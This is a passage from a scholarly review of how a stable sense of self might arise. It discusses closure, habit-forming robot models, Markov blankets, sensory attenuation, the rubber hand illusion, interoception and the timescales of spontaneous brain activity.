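Most social contact would not pass the test, which limits the problem. If a friend leaves the kitchen, the cook may slow down or burn the onions, but she keeps cooking, so the friend was only an influence. However, the result depends on how we describe the process. If the process is *cooking together*, it stops when the friend leaves. The 2013 robots have the same ambiguity, since a neuron without its partner keeps working but its chaotic activity ends.

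Di Paolo and Thompson's account also allows for nested networks. Once a set of processes is closed, they argue, finding further dependencies may reveal a larger network, but the smaller one stays closed. The sailor remains a closed system inside the closed system of the crew, just as her cells remain closed systems inside her. This is a good answer to the worry that she stops being a separate individual when she joins the crew. But it leaves at least three levels of individual (cell, sailor and crew), and closure doesn't determine which of them has the sense of self.

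One could try to pick out the right level by how strongly and quickly processes depend on one another. If the companion fell overboard, the sailor would have to sleep in short stretches but might still reach land, whereas if her own heart stopped, the rest of her body would fail within minutes. Dependencies within a body are usually denser and more urgent than those between people, which probably helps explain why the body is such a natural candidate for the self. This can't be the whole explanation, because conjoined twins who share a blood supply may need each other's organs as urgently as their own, and they are still two people who can tell themselves apart.

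### Habits that keep themselves going

Metabolism is much the same in shy people and loud ones, so if self-sustaining organisation is to explain why someone remains recognisably herself, behaviour must have something like it too. Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, propose that habits are such an organisation. They compare a habit to a path across a meadow. Walking wears down the grass, which makes people more likely to walk there, and the path grows over if people stop using it.

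Their model controls a simulated robot. At each moment, the readings of its sensors and the speeds of its motors define a point in an abstract space. As the robot moves, the model leaves markers in this space, which the researchers call nodes. Each records where the robot was and how its state was changing. When the robot later comes near a node, the node pushes the motors to change as they did before and also draws the robot back towards the familiar state. Each node has a weight *w*, which starts at zero and changes according to

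d*w*/d*t* = −1 + 10*c*.

Here *c* is the closeness of the robot's present state to the node, from 1 for an exact match down to almost 0. When the robot is far from the node, the −1 makes the node's weight fall steadily. With the published settings, an unvisited node loses half its influence relative to a new one in about 440 units of time. A node gains weight whenever *c* is above 0.1, which requires the robot's state to differ from the node by no more than about five per cent of a sensor's or motor's full range. A behaviour therefore lasts only if it regularly brings the robot back to the states that produce it.

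In the first experiment, the robot could only move back and forth along a line with a light on it. For 20 units of time, Egbert and Barandiaran made it oscillate on one side of the light. Then they handed control to the nodes, and the robot kept oscillating at about the same distance from the light, with about the same speed and range. When the researchers moved it back to its starting point at time 35, it soon returned to the same oscillation.

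A second robot, with two wheels and two light sensors, moved freely in a square arena. The researchers trained separate copies for 100 time units to head straight for the light, wiggle towards it, or avoid it. Every 50 units, they put the robot in a random place and set its motors to random speeds. The trained behaviours lasted well beyond the time the original nodes could have remained effective without visits, so the robot's behaviour was maintaining the nodes, which in turn sustained the behaviour.

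In the last experiment, the researchers skipped the training and started with 5,000 random nodes. The robot still fell into a handful of repeating patterns, which they sorted by eye into five groups. In all five, it stayed within a certain range of distances from the light. In other runs, some habits brought about their own end. One robot turned in tight loops that drifted towards the light until it reached unfamiliar states and another pattern took over.

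The model comes closer than metabolism to what a stable self needs, because the robot returns to the same behaviour after an interruption, and its own history determines which behaviour that is. A person cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen may similarly return to her usual way of working once the board and knife are in reach. Perhaps a set of such habits could carry a recognisable style from one situation to another.

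The experiments support only part of this. Egbert and Barandiaran moved the robot but did not change its environment, and they expect that a moving light, or no light, would change which patterns are stable. They also note that returning to an earlier state becomes harder as the number of sensors and motors grows, and a human body has a great many. People also still feel like themselves after weeks in hospital, when they can follow few of their routines, so their sense of continuity must be able to outlast a long break in those routines. Bodily memory may help explain this continuity.

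The model also does not give habits a clear boundary. Egbert and Barandiaran say a habit includes both the repeated activity and the surroundings that make it possible, so it is not "purely in the head". If someone's evening habit is arguing with her sister, the sister is part of the habit. It is also unclear whether a program can be precarious at all. Di Paolo and Thompson think a decay term such as the −1 in the equation only approximates precariousness, because nothing in the simulation threatens the decay term itself.

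### Markov blankets

A rival approach looks for the boundary in statistics. It belongs to the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's proposal that living things persist by keeping down a quantity called free energy, which sets an upper limit on how surprising their sensory states are. To apply it, a researcher divides the world into a system's internal states μ, the external states η, and a set of states *b* between them. The states *b* form a Markov blanket if

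*p*(μ, η | *b*) = *p*(μ | *b*) *p*(η | *b*).

Once we know the state of the blanket, learning more about the outside tells us nothing further about the inside, and vice versa. The two sides still affect each other, but only through the blanket. Friston and his colleagues divide it into sensory states, through which the world affects the system, and active states, through which the system affects the world. This looks ideal for explaining how a self stays stable, since it describes a boundary that remains in place while the system and the world interact through it.

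Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2021) that the term "Markov blanket" has changed its meaning. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a property of diagrams that show which variables depend on which. They help a statistician ignore irrelevant variables, and they are part of the model, not of the system it describes. Friston's followers often treat them as physical boundaries, such as a cell membrane, but the mathematics does not justify this.

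Their main example is a simulation that Friston published in 2013. Particles in a thick fluid attracted and repelled one another over short distances until they formed a blob. Friston then drew up a table of which particles affected which, took the eight most densely connected as the internal states, and worked out their blanket. The blanket particles surrounded the eight like a membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising, because when particles affect only their neighbours, a blanket will always consist of neighbours. Friston's table also left out some of the forces in the simulation. Most importantly, he had to choose the internal states before he could find their blanket, and a different choice would have produced a different blanket.

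A Markov blanket can fit a real body badly, as the knee-jerk reflex shows. A variable's blanket includes its causes, its effects and any other causes of those effects. Neurons in the spine make the leg kick, and either a command from the patient's brain or a tap from the doctor's hammer can set them off. If we take the brain's command as internal, the spinal neurons are its effect and the hammer is another cause of that effect, so the hammer becomes part of the patient's blanket.

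Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, reply that there is a continuum between blankets as tools and blankets as real features of the world. Even if they are right, a defender still needs evidence about a particular system to show where on the continuum its blanket lies. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (2026) provides such evidence for a simple case, Gray–Scott spots, which are patches in a simulated chemical mixture that keep their shape and divide, rather like cells. The inside of a spot did not become independent of the outside once the concentration at its boundary and the flow across it were known. Other variables or a thicker boundary might still do better, and the free-energy limit on surprise holds either way. But a spot can evidently maintain a visible edge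 that is not a Markov blanket in the strict sense.

Some researchers now combine the two approaches and put closure first. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a theory of agency, uses Markov blankets but treats them as meaningful only after closure and self-maintenance have marked out a living organisation. These determine what counts as inside, which Friston had to choose by hand. But because the blankets depend on closure, they can't solve its problem with the two sailors. In any case, blankets nest as readily as closed networks do. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) extends them from cells up to social groups and colonies, so the crew could have one too.

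### From a persisting organisation to a feeling of persisting

Even if closure did single out the sailor, it would explain why she persists but not why she feels that she does. A tree has a closed and precarious organisation and presumably feels nothing. The sailor's metabolism continues through dreamless sleep, when her sense of self is gone, and metabolism also continues in people with schizophrenia whose sense of self is breaking down. Such an organisation therefore cannot be sufficient for a sense of self.

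Some enactive writers infer a link between the body's self-organisation and the experience of agency. Hila (2025), in *An Enactivist Approach to Human-Computer Interaction*, holds that the two are continuous because agency belongs to the whole organism. He proposes to measure the experience of agency through emotional arousal, brain rhythms linked to attention, and people's own reports. These could show how absorbed someone is in a task, but they do not measure closure, so even a good result would leave the link untested.

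Stapleton and Froese make the more careful claim that an agent with needs must have a body that it feels, but may lack any explicit sense of being a subject. They think this sense requires self-maintenance, which in large animals works through a nervous system that senses the body's internal state. On this account, closure gives a creature something to lose, and so a point of view from which things go well or badly. It remains to be explained how the creature comes to feel that this point of view is its own and is the same one over time.

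A 2026 conference paper, *What is the Enactive Account of the Human Self?*, questions whether enactive theorists should look for a single account of the self. It criticises Kyselo, who holds that the self is a network of social relations mediated by the body, and the philosopher Michelle Maiese, who holds that it is a living body that social life shapes but does not constitute. The paper starts from the enactive premise that all knowledge serves the needs of some living knower. If so, a scientific account of the self is a model that someone builds for a purpose, and two models with different purposes need not compete. The word "I" also covers bodily ownership, social identity and much else, so the paper returns to Varela's view that identity exists at many overlapping levels, none of which fully captures what a person is.

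This accounts for the boat example, where the sailor is an individual to a doctor and part of a crew to the coastguard. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that first made closure attractive, that a cell marks itself off whether or not anyone is modelling it. Both can be true if observers choose the level but the loops they find there are real. Even then, people usually feel like one person rather than several overlapping systems, and according to the paper that unity arises only in language. If so, someone who loses her language after a stroke should also lose the sense of being a single person, which researchers could check.

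## Telling one's own actions and body from the world

Infants begin to tell their own movements from other events before they can speak, so at least part of the boundary between self and world cannot come from language. Nguyen, Georgie and colleagues (2020), in *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots*, trace the beginnings of this ability to the womb. Fetuses move spontaneously from about seven or eight weeks of gestation, and once their skin becomes sensitive, their movements inevitably produce sensations. They often touch their own mouths and feet. From these regular pairings of movement and sensation, a child learns what its body can do, and within about nine months of birth it starts to act to bring about particular effects.

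Psychologists distinguish two feelings that usually occur together. The sense of agency is the feeling of causing an action, and the sense of ownership is the feeling that a body or an experience is one's own. If a friend lifts the cook's arm to look at a burn, the cook still feels that the arm is hers, but not that she caused the movement.

### Predicting the results of a movement

Pressure on a fingertip excites the same nerve endings whoever applies it, so the brain cannot tell from the skin's signal alone who is pressing. On the standard account, it solves this by keeping a copy, called an efference copy, of each command it sends to the muscles. A forward model, a neural circuit that has learned how the body responds to commands, uses this copy and the body's current position to predict what the person is about to feel. The brain then compares the prediction with the actual sensation.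 It weakens its response if the two match but responds at full strength to a sensation it did not predict, which helps to mark that sensation as coming from outside.

Kilteni and Ehrsson (2020), in *Functional Connectivity between the Cerebellum and Somatosensory Areas Implements the Attenuation*, imagine someone who could not tell the effects of her own actions from events in the world. The room would seem to move whenever she moved her eyes, and she would tickle herself whenever she touched her own body. The mechanism that makes this distinction should also help two people singing together tell their voices apart, because each can use her motor commands to predict her own voice but not her partner's.

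The force-matching task measures how much weaker a self-made touch feels than an external one. A motor presses a probe onto the participant's left index finger for three seconds, and she then has three seconds to reproduce the force on the same finger. In the direct condition, she uses her right index finger to press a sensor just above the left one, and the motor transmits the force to the left finger, so that it feels much as if one finger were pressing the other. In the indirect condition, she sets the motor's force by moving a slider.

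In *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*, Valè, Tomić and colleagues (2025) gathered results on this task from 121 people, including 28 from Kilteni and Ehrsson's experiment, and analysed the 117 with complete data. The forces ranged from 1 to 3.5 newtons, roughly the weight of 100 to 350 grams. When people pressed directly, they used too much force at every level, as if their own touch felt too weak. They were much more accurate with the slider but still made some errors, probably because they remembered each force as closer to the average of the earlier ones than it was. Memory should distort both methods equally, so Valè and colleagues compared direct presses with slider settings for the same target.

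The results fitted a model in which the brain divides the strength of a self-made touch by a factor *K*:

felt strength = actual strength / *K*.

The average *K* was 1.61, so a self-made touch felt about 38 per cent weaker than the same force from the slider (1 − 1/1.61 = 0.38). A person would have to press with about 3.2 newtons to feel the same force as 2 newtons from the slider. A model in which the brain subtracts a fixed amount from every self-made touch fitted less well than one in which it divides by *K*. Division requires the brain to predict how strong a touch will be, whereas subtraction would require only a rough expectation that a touch is coming. Division also explains why people can still feel their own lightest touches, which subtraction might remove.

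If attenuation depends on a prediction, errors in the prediction should make attenuation vary from trial to trial. Valè and colleagues found this extra variation in direct presses, even after they accounted for the fact that stronger presses tend to vary more.

Some researchers think the dulling can be explained without prediction. Moving a limb dulls touch on that limb, and perhaps pressing hard with one hand dulls touch on the other hand too. An earlier experiment had varied how much of the right finger's force reached the left finger, transmitting half, all or double. To produce the same touch, the right finger had to press four times as hard when half the force was transmitted as when it was doubled. If effort caused the dulling, *K* should have been largest when people pressed hardest, but it was nearly the same in all three conditions (1.18, 1.20 and 1.19). The experiment had no slider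 condition, so Valè and colleagues used the slider results from their larger sample. This makes the absolute values of *K* uncertain but should affect the comparison between them much less.

The prediction probably depends on the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Kilteni and Ehrsson scanned their 28 participants before the force-matching task. The weaker people's own touch felt to them, the more closely activity in their cerebellum was related to activity in the areas of the cortex that process touch, a measure called functional connectivity. Kilteni and Ehrsson call this conclusive evidence of the cerebellum's role, but a correlation across 28 people is too weak to be conclusive. *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* offers another explanation of attenuation, in which the brain doesn't cancel anything. In its simulations, self-made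 sensations seem weaker because the brain is less confident in its estimates of them.

### Attenuation is not the same as agency

The brain does not attenuate every touch that a person causes. People who move the slider know that they are causing the force, yet the touch is not attenuated. Moving the hands 15 centimetres or more apart also reduces attenuation considerably, although the person is still pressing. The mechanism seems to respond to touch that follows from a movement in a familiar bodily way, so the feeling of having caused something must draw on other information as well.

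Differences between people also show that attenuation is a poor measure of how firmly they distinguish themselves from others. In another sample that Valè and colleagues analysed, *K* rose from 1.45 in young adults to 1.97 in older ones, but this does not imply that older people are more certain who is touching them. Patients with schizophrenia, who can lose the sense of agency, showed weaker attenuation than normal, but weak attenuation alone cannot explain that loss if healthy people show almost no attenuation when they use the slider.

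Prediction also cannot distinguish self from other in every case. It relies on a copy of the command that produces a movement, and people do not command their moods the way they command their fingers. This may be one reason people can mistake a friend's gloom for their own but never mistake her hand on their shoulder for their own hand.

### The rubber hand illusion

People also feel that a hand is theirs when it is lying still, so agency cannot fully explain ownership. To study ownership separately, researchers hide a participant's hand, put a rubber one in view in a plausible position, and stroke both at the same time and in the same places. According to *Recalibration of hand position sense during unconscious active and passive movement*, most people begin to feel that the rubber hand is theirs after about 10 to 15 seconds. If they then close their eyes and point to their hidden hand,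 they usually point too far towards the rubber one. Psychologists call this error proprioceptive drift, after proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are.

A standard explanation of the drift starts from the fact that the eyes and the joints both provide evidence about where a hand is. Neither is perfectly accurate, so the best estimate is a weighted average that relies more on the more reliable sense. *Separate multisensory integration processes for ownership and localization of body parts* gives the formula:

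*S* = *w*ᵥ*S*ᵥ + *w*ₚ*S*ₚ, where *w*ᵥ = (1/σᵥ²) / (1/σᵥ² + 1/σₚ²) and *w*ₚ = 1 − *w*ᵥ.

*S*ᵥ is the hand's position estimated from vision, and *S*ₚ is its position estimated from proprioception. The standard deviations σᵥ and σₚ measure the typical error of each estimate. Suppose the rubber hand lies 15 centimetres to the right of the real one, σᵥ is about 1 centimetre and σₚ is about 2. Then *w*ᵥ = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and *w*ₚ = 0.2. If the real hand is at 0, the combined estimate is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 0 = 12 centimetres, so the person should feel her hand most of the way towards the rubber one. She should also feel more certain of its position than she would using either sense alone, because the combined standard deviation is about 0.9 centimetres.

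Observed drift goes in the predicted direction. It also seems to be a compromise between the senses, since it affects both hands. Xaver Fuchs, Riemer and colleagues (2016), in *Perceptual drifts of real and artificial limbs in the rubber hand illusion*, asked people to point at the artificial hand as well as their own, and found that the felt positions of the two hands had moved towards each other.

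The weighted-average formula predicts less well when the distance changes. With the same weights, a rubber hand 30 centimetres away should shift the felt position of the real hand by 24 centimetres, twice as much as one 15 centimetres away. But *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* reports that this drift shrinks or disappears when the hands are further apart. It also shrinks when the brushes stroke the two hands out of sync, even though the timing doesn't make either sense less reliable about position. The brain apparently has to decide whether the two position estimates concern the same hand before it averages them.

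Samad, Chung and Shams (2015), in *Perception of Body Ownership Is Driven by Bayesian Sensory Inference*, therefore treat ownership as an inference about causes. Let *p* be the probability, before any stroking, that what the person sees and what she feels come from one hand. Let *R* be how many times more likely the signals are if they come from one hand than if they come from two. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a single hand is then

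*Rp* / (*Rp* + 1 − *p*).

If *p* is 0.1 and well-timed strokes in the right place make *R* equal to 20, the probability is 2/2.9, or about 69 per cent. If the hands are so far apart that *R* is only 2, it falls to about 18 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but Samad and colleagues used the same reasoning to predict that if the rubber hand is close enough to the real one, some people will feel that it is theirs before anyone touches it. A large share of participants did, and synchronous stroking strengthened the feeling.

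This result supported the model but did not test it strictly. *Uncertainty-based inference of a common cause for body ownership* notes that Samad and colleagues compared their simulations with group results and did not fit the model to each person's answers. Another group did fit such a model, but to errors in reaching, which may reflect how the brain controls the arm and reveal little about ownership.

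The concern is justified, because drift and ownership do not always occur together, and a person can misjudge where her hand is without being unsure whose it is. Rohde, Di Luca and Ernst (2011), in *The Rubber Hand Illusion*, interrupted the stroking at intervals to measure drift and found that it did not reliably accompany the feeling of ownership. Abdulkarim and Ehrsson (2015), in *No causal link between changes in hand position sense and feeling*, mechanically moved people's hidden hands and found that changing the felt position did not change the feeling of ownership. However, Abdulkarim, Hayatou and Ehrsson (2021), in *Sustained rubber hand illusion after the end of visuotactile stimulation*, found that the two effects fade at a similar rate once the stroking ends. They may therefore share a cause even though neither produces the other.

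### What shifts and what stays fixed

The illusion also works with faces and whole bodies. *The multisensory basis of the self* (Tsakiris, 2016) reviews experiments in which people watched a stranger's face while a brush stroked that face and their own at the same time. Afterwards they rated the stranger as looking more like them, and in pictures that blended the two faces in different proportions, they accepted more of the stranger's features as their own. In a whole-body version, people wore a headset that showed a virtual body two metres in front of them. When they felt touches at the same time as they saw them on the virtual body, they felt as if that body were theirs. Other participants felt that they were sitting behind their own bodies, looking at themselves as if at someone else.

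Experiencing a different body can even change how people classify themselves. Tsakiris describes people who took on the body of a four-year-old child in virtual reality and then associated themselves more readily with childlike categories than with adult ones. He also reports that people's real hand cooled as they came to feel that a rubber hand was their own. Other experiments gave conflicting results, and *Absence of reliable physiological signature of illusory body ownership* found no reliable physiological sign of the illusion.

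But the change has limits. People who accept the rubber hand as theirs often feel that their real hand has disappeared, so the rubber hand replaces it and the body keeps its usual form. In the test with blended faces, the line between "me" and "the other person" moved, but people still drew one, and they could not have done the task without it.

Newen makes a similar point about out-of-body experiences. A person may be wrong about where she is being touched, but she still experiences being touched. He thinks that people register their own bodily and emotional states, at least minimally, in every episode of self-consciousness, and that this anchors the episode in a living body. The illusions are compatible with this but do not prove it. Researchers changed what people saw and felt on their skin but not the signals from inside their bodies, so the results do not show how much of the self would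 remain if those signals changed too.

### Signals from inside the body

Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal state, such as heartbeat, breathing and hunger. Tsakiris proposes that it keeps the bodily self stable, while sight and touch make it changeable. Another person can stroke the cook's hand or put a rubber one in its place, but cannot produce her heartbeat. When she leaves her kitchen for a crowded street, nearly everything she sees and hears changes. If she runs for a bus, her heart speeds up too, but it slows down again within minutes, because her nervous system and hormones keep her blood oxygen, temperature and heart rate within a safe range.

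Davis and colleagues add that these signals repeat in cycles and change little over long periods. The brain may therefore come to expect a stable body so strongly that a person overlooks gradual changes in herself.

The psychiatrist Thomas Fuchs gives interoception an even more basic role in *The Circularity of the Embodied Mind* (2020). He distinguishes two kinds of loop. In the loops of self-regulation, the brain receives signals from the organs and adjusts them through nerves and hormones. He thinks this continuous exchange produces a basic bodily sense of self, a feeling of being alive that always includes some degree of comfort or discomfort. Sensorimotor loops connect the organism with its surroundings and give it a sense of itself as acting in a world, which he calls the "ecological" self.

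Fuchs argues that sensorimotor loops are rooted in self-regulation. An animal looks for food because its body needs energy, and it often starts before the need becomes urgent. Hunger connects the current state of its body with a meal still some distance away. A robot could have sensors and motors without this self-regulation, so Fuchs thinks sensorimotor loops alone do not make a self.

This distinction suggests an answer to the 2013 question. A person's dealings with the world could change from minute to minute while the regulation of her body gave her a fairly constant background. The two kinds of loop still interact, since an argument with a friend raises the heart rate just as running for a bus does. But self-regulation brings the body back to a certain range, and recovering from absorption in other people depends partly on that return.

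Fuchs also denies that the brain produces the basic self by building a model of the body. He argues that brain and body influence each other so continuously that no part of the loop represents another, and that self-awareness belongs to the whole loop. This argument infers that the body is part of what makes up self-awareness from the fact that it constantly interacts with the brain. Adams and Aizawa reject the same kind of inference when it is used to argue that a notebook can be part of its user's mind, and the inference is no stronger when applied to the body. A steady body could serve as a background to experience even if the experience itself depended only on the brain.

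### Heartbeats and thoughts about oneself

If bodily signals contribute to the self, the brain's response to them should be related to how much people's thoughts are about themselves. Babo-Rebelo, Wolpert and colleagues (2016), in *Is the cardiac monitoring function related to the self*, tested this in 16 healthy people using magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Participants looked at a point on a screen and let their minds wander for 13 to 30 seconds until a signal interrupted them. They then rated the interrupted thought on several scales. The "I" scale measured how much they were the one acting or perceiving in the thought, and the "Me" scale measured how much the thought was about them. "I will make a phone call" scores high on the "I" scale and low on the "Me" scale, whereas "I am thirsty" scores high on both.

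The researchers examined the brain's response to the two heartbeats just before each interruption. The response differed with the "I" rating in one region near the midline of the brain and with the "Me" rating in another. Both regions belong to the default mode network, a set of areas more active during rest and thought about oneself than during many tasks that direct attention outward. The response in the right anterior insula, which many researchers associate with interoception, also differed with the "I" rating, but less strongly.

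Babo-Rebelo and colleagues then looked for the same effects in five patients with epilepsy who had electrodes inside their brains for medical reasons. They found each midline effect in one patient, and the insula effect in one of the two patients they could test for it. For the patient with the "Me" effect, they shuffled the timing of the heartbeats 1,000 times. Only three of the shuffled versions gave a result as strong as the real one, so the effect depended on the heartbeats. The ratings for the two midline effects were unrelated to the patients' heart rates, which suggests that the brain's response changed without a change in the heart's rhythm.

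Later experiments extended the finding to other people and other bodies. In *Neural responses to heartbeats distinguish self from other during imagination*, the brain's response to heartbeats depended on whether people imagined themselves or a friend in a scene. The review *Brain State Relays Self-Processing and Heartbeat-Evoked Cortical Responses* describes a full-body illusion in which the response about 250 to 305 milliseconds after each heartbeat varied with how strongly people identified with the body they saw.

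These results connect the heart with the self, but they do not quite support the idea of a steady background, because in all of them the brain's response to the heartbeat varied between thoughts or conditions. That fits better with a proposal by Babo-Rebelo's group and others that the response marks some thoughts as being about oneself. Such a marker could help a person tell thoughts about herself from thoughts about a friend, but it would not necessarily make her feel like the same person from day to day. The experiments also recorded the response without altering it, so it could be a result of thinking about oneself rather than part of what makes a thought feel like one's own.

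### Do people who sense their heartbeat resist the illusion?

For a more direct test of whether interoception stabilises the self, researchers have asked whether people who sense their bodies well are harder to fool. Tsakiris and two colleagues reported in 2011 that they are. Participants counted their heartbeats silently while a machine recorded them. In one common way of scoring this task, a researcher calculates

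accuracy = 1 − |recorded beats − counted beats| / recorded beats,

so someone who counts 45 of 60 beats scores 0.75. People with lower scores had a stronger rubber hand illusion. A later study found the same pattern in children aged 8 to 17.

Tsakiris explains the result by the reliability of the signals, as in the formula for sight and felt position. If a person has precise signals from inside her body, her brain gives them more weight, and they are evidence against owning a hand that sends no such signals. The explanation also covers an experiment with the opposite result, in which people who sensed their heartbeat well had the stronger illusion. The virtual hand in that experiment pulsed in time with their own hearts, so the internal signals were evidence that the hand was theirs.

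The 2011 result has not held up well. In *Revisiting the relationship between illusory hand ownership induced by visuotactile synchrony*, Yamagata, Ichikawa and colleagues (2023) tested 50 new participants and reanalysed data from 58 people in an earlier study. Heartbeat accuracy accounted for about 1 per cent of the differences in susceptibility to the illusion in the first group and 2 per cent in the second, but these estimates were so uncertain that a modest effect in either direction remained possible. Only 12 of the 50 new participants clearly experienced the illusion, perhaps because the soft rubber fingers moved oddly and thick gloves dulled the strokes. The illusion worked much better in the older data, which still showed no link with heartbeat accuracy. Yamagata and colleagues also searched 93 articles that cited the 2011 study and found no rigorous replication of its result for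 ownership.

Most other attempts had similar results. *Absence of reliable physiological signature of illusory body ownership* compared 34 people with high or low heartbeat accuracy. The drift data were about three times as likely if the groups were the same as if they differed, and the ownership ratings about twice as likely. Kaneno, Pasqualotto and Ashida (2024), in *Influence of interoception and body movement on the rubber hand illusion*, also found no association in the classic version of the illusion. In a virtual-reality study, *Interoception, alexithymia, and motor congruency*, Savickaite, Gupta and Kannan (2026) found a trend in the reverse direction, with better heartbeat counters feeling slightly more ownership of a virtual hand that moved as theirs did. But the trend was not statistically reliable, and the study had only 26 participants, ten fewer than planned.

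Some evidence supports the other side. Bekrater-Bodmann, Azevedo and colleagues (2020), in *Interoceptive Awareness Is Negatively Related to the Exteroceptive Manipulation of Bodily Self-Location*, found that people with greater interoceptive awareness were less easily induced to feel outside their bodies. *The Vagus Nerve as a Gateway to Body Ownership* reports an experiment that stimulated the vagus nerve, which carries signals between the internal organs and the brain. People were less susceptible to a virtual hand illusion during real stimulation than during sham stimulation. This is better evidence of cause and effect than any correlation with heartbeat counting, although the stimulation could have worked by changing arousal or attention.

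On balance, the 2011 finding is too unreliable to show that interoception stabilizes the bodily self. The failed replications do not refute the wider proposal, partly because heartbeat counting is a crude test of it. Someone who knows that a resting heart beats about once a second can score well without feeling anything. A person who feels nothing and guesses badly still has a regulated heart that sends signals to the brain. If those signals steady the self without reaching awareness, the ability to count heartbeats may be irrelevant.

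### From seconds to years

The mechanisms with the best evidence also work over the shortest times. The brain predicts the feel of a touch within a fraction of a second, and a rubber hand can begin to feel like one's own in 10 to 15 seconds and stop feeling that way soon after the stroking ends. Yet people feel they are the same person over decades. Davis and colleagues suggest that slower bodily rhythms, such as digestion, could help connect these timescales, but most of the 13 papers on interoception they reviewed in 2026 were theoretical. They found no study that directly tested whether people with impaired interoception have a weaker sense of being the same person over time.

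## Spontaneous brain activity and its timescales

Like digestion and breathing, slow changes in brain activity could connect one moment of a person's life with the next. Parts of the brain change slowly even when little is happening around the person. Froese and colleagues had this kind of activity in mind in 2013 when they suggested that endogenous processes help keep the self stable. Neuroscientists usually call it spontaneous activity and record it while people sit or lie still without a task. It can explain a stable self only if passing events have little influence on it and its steadiness is related to how people experience themselves.

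### The brain at rest

An adult's brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest. Starting a demanding task usually raises the brain's energy use by less than 5 per cent. If a cook stops following her recipe and stares out of the window, her brain still uses almost as much energy as before.

Current sensations also have less control over the cortex than one might expect. Neuroscientists recorded from awake ferrets' visual cortex, the part of the cortex where sight should matter most, and found that films only slightly changed the pattern of correlations between neurons. The neurons did respond to the films, but mostly by modifying activity that was already under way.

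These findings show that spontaneous activity is substantial, but they don't connect it with the self, because a system with no self can also use most of its energy when nothing outside is acting on it.

### The default mode network

The best reason to suspect a connection between spontaneous activity and the self comes from the default mode network, which is usually more active at rest than during outward tasks. Its core lies along the midline, where the two halves of the brain meet, and includes the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and the posterior cingulate cortex, further back. These areas also become more active when people judge whether adjectives such as "shy" or "generous" describe them. Northoff, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *From rest to task*, take this overlap as a sign that spontaneous activity already contains a representation of the self before any stimulus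 activates it.

A simpler explanation for the overlap is that people with nothing to do in a scanner probably think about themselves, for example by recalling an awkward conversation from the day before. If so, the overlap only shows that thinking about oneself looks similar in the brain whether or not a researcher asked for it. The network also contributes to remembering, planning and working out what other people believe, so its activity alone can't explain how a person distinguishes thoughts about herself from thoughts about a friend.

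Experiments that look at the moment before a stimulus are more informative, because they show what follows spontaneous activity. In studies that Northoff and colleagues review, higher activity in midline areas just before a stimulus predicted that people would rate the stimulus as more closely related to themselves. Similarly, Geisler and Meyer (2025) found a pattern across the default mode network that, when it appeared spontaneously during a short mental break, predicted how much people would want to focus on themselves a few seconds later. They identified the pattern in 32 people and then looked for it in resting scans of another 1,086. People who scored high on internalizing, a tendency associated with disorders such as depression, moved in and out of the pattern in similar ways.

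So spontaneous activity seems to influence how much people think about themselves. But a pattern that lasts only seconds is unlikely to keep the sense of self stable, and wanting to think about oneself is different from feeling like the same person over time.

Lian and Northoff (2021) draw a stronger conclusion from brain-imaging studies of autistic people, in whom the network works differently. *The Lost Neural Hierarchy of the Autistic Self* reviews 19 studies that used tasks about the self and 97 that scanned people at rest. During the tasks, activity in the front part of the network was usually weaker in autistic people than in others. At rest, the front and back parts were usually less closely connected. Lian and Northoff conclude that autistic people are "locked out" of their mental self, which goes far beyond what the scans show. The findings for the back part of the network varied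 between tasks, and much of the behaviour they cite, such as saying "I" less often or rarely mentioning one's own feelings, concerns how people describe themselves. Someone who says little about herself can still be sure that she is the same person she was last year.

### How long activity resembles its own past

How quickly the brain's activity changes may matter more than where it is active. A region's intrinsic neural timescale is how long its spontaneous activity stays correlated with its own past. Researchers measure it by correlating a recording with a time-shifted copy of itself. With no shift the correlation is 1, and it falls as the shift grows. The shift at which it reaches 0.5 is often called the autocorrelation window. *The Self and Its Right Insula* (Scalabrini, Wolman and Northoff, 2021) gives the example of a 0.06-second window, which means that the signal has a correlation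 of 0.5 with itself 0.06 seconds earlier.

A simple model shows why a long timescale might protect a region from disturbance. Let *x*(*t*) be the region's activity at step *t*, and let *u*(*t*) be its input, which varies at random from one step to the next:

*x*(*t*) = φ*x*(*t* − 1) + (1 − φ)*u*(*t*).

The number φ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the region gives to its own previous state, and the input gets the remaining weight. After *k* steps, the activity's correlation with its starting point is φᵏ. Once the region has settled into its usual range of fluctuation, its variance as a share of the input's variance is

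(1 − φ)² / (1 − φ²) = (1 − φ) / (1 + φ).

The table compares a fast region with a slow one.

| | Fast region (φ = 0.5) | Slow region (φ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the input's variance that reaches the region's activity | 33% | 5% |
| Steps until the correlation with the past halves | 1 | 6.6 |
| Immediate effect of a single jolt of size 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Steps needed to register 90% of a lasting change | 4 | 22 |

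The slow region is harder to disturb, but it also responds more slowly to a real change. If a person's sense of how she stands with a friend worked like this, one rude remark would hardly affect it, but she would also take a long time to notice that the friendship had ended. Disturbances also fade more slowly in the slow region. The jolt at first moves the fast region five times as far, but three steps later the slow region is still displaced by 0.073 and the fast region by only 0.063.

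The protection depends on the model's assumption that a region that gives more weight to its past gives less weight to its input. Researchers cannot test this assumption by measuring the timescale. If the input always had full weight, so that *x*(*t*) = φ*x*(*t* − 1) + *u*(*t*), the correlations with the past would be the same, and so would the timescale. But disturbances would accumulate, and the slow region's variance would be about 5.3 times that of its input, compared with 1.3 times for the fast region. A long timescale therefore shows that a region's activity changes slowly, but not that outside events have little effect on it.

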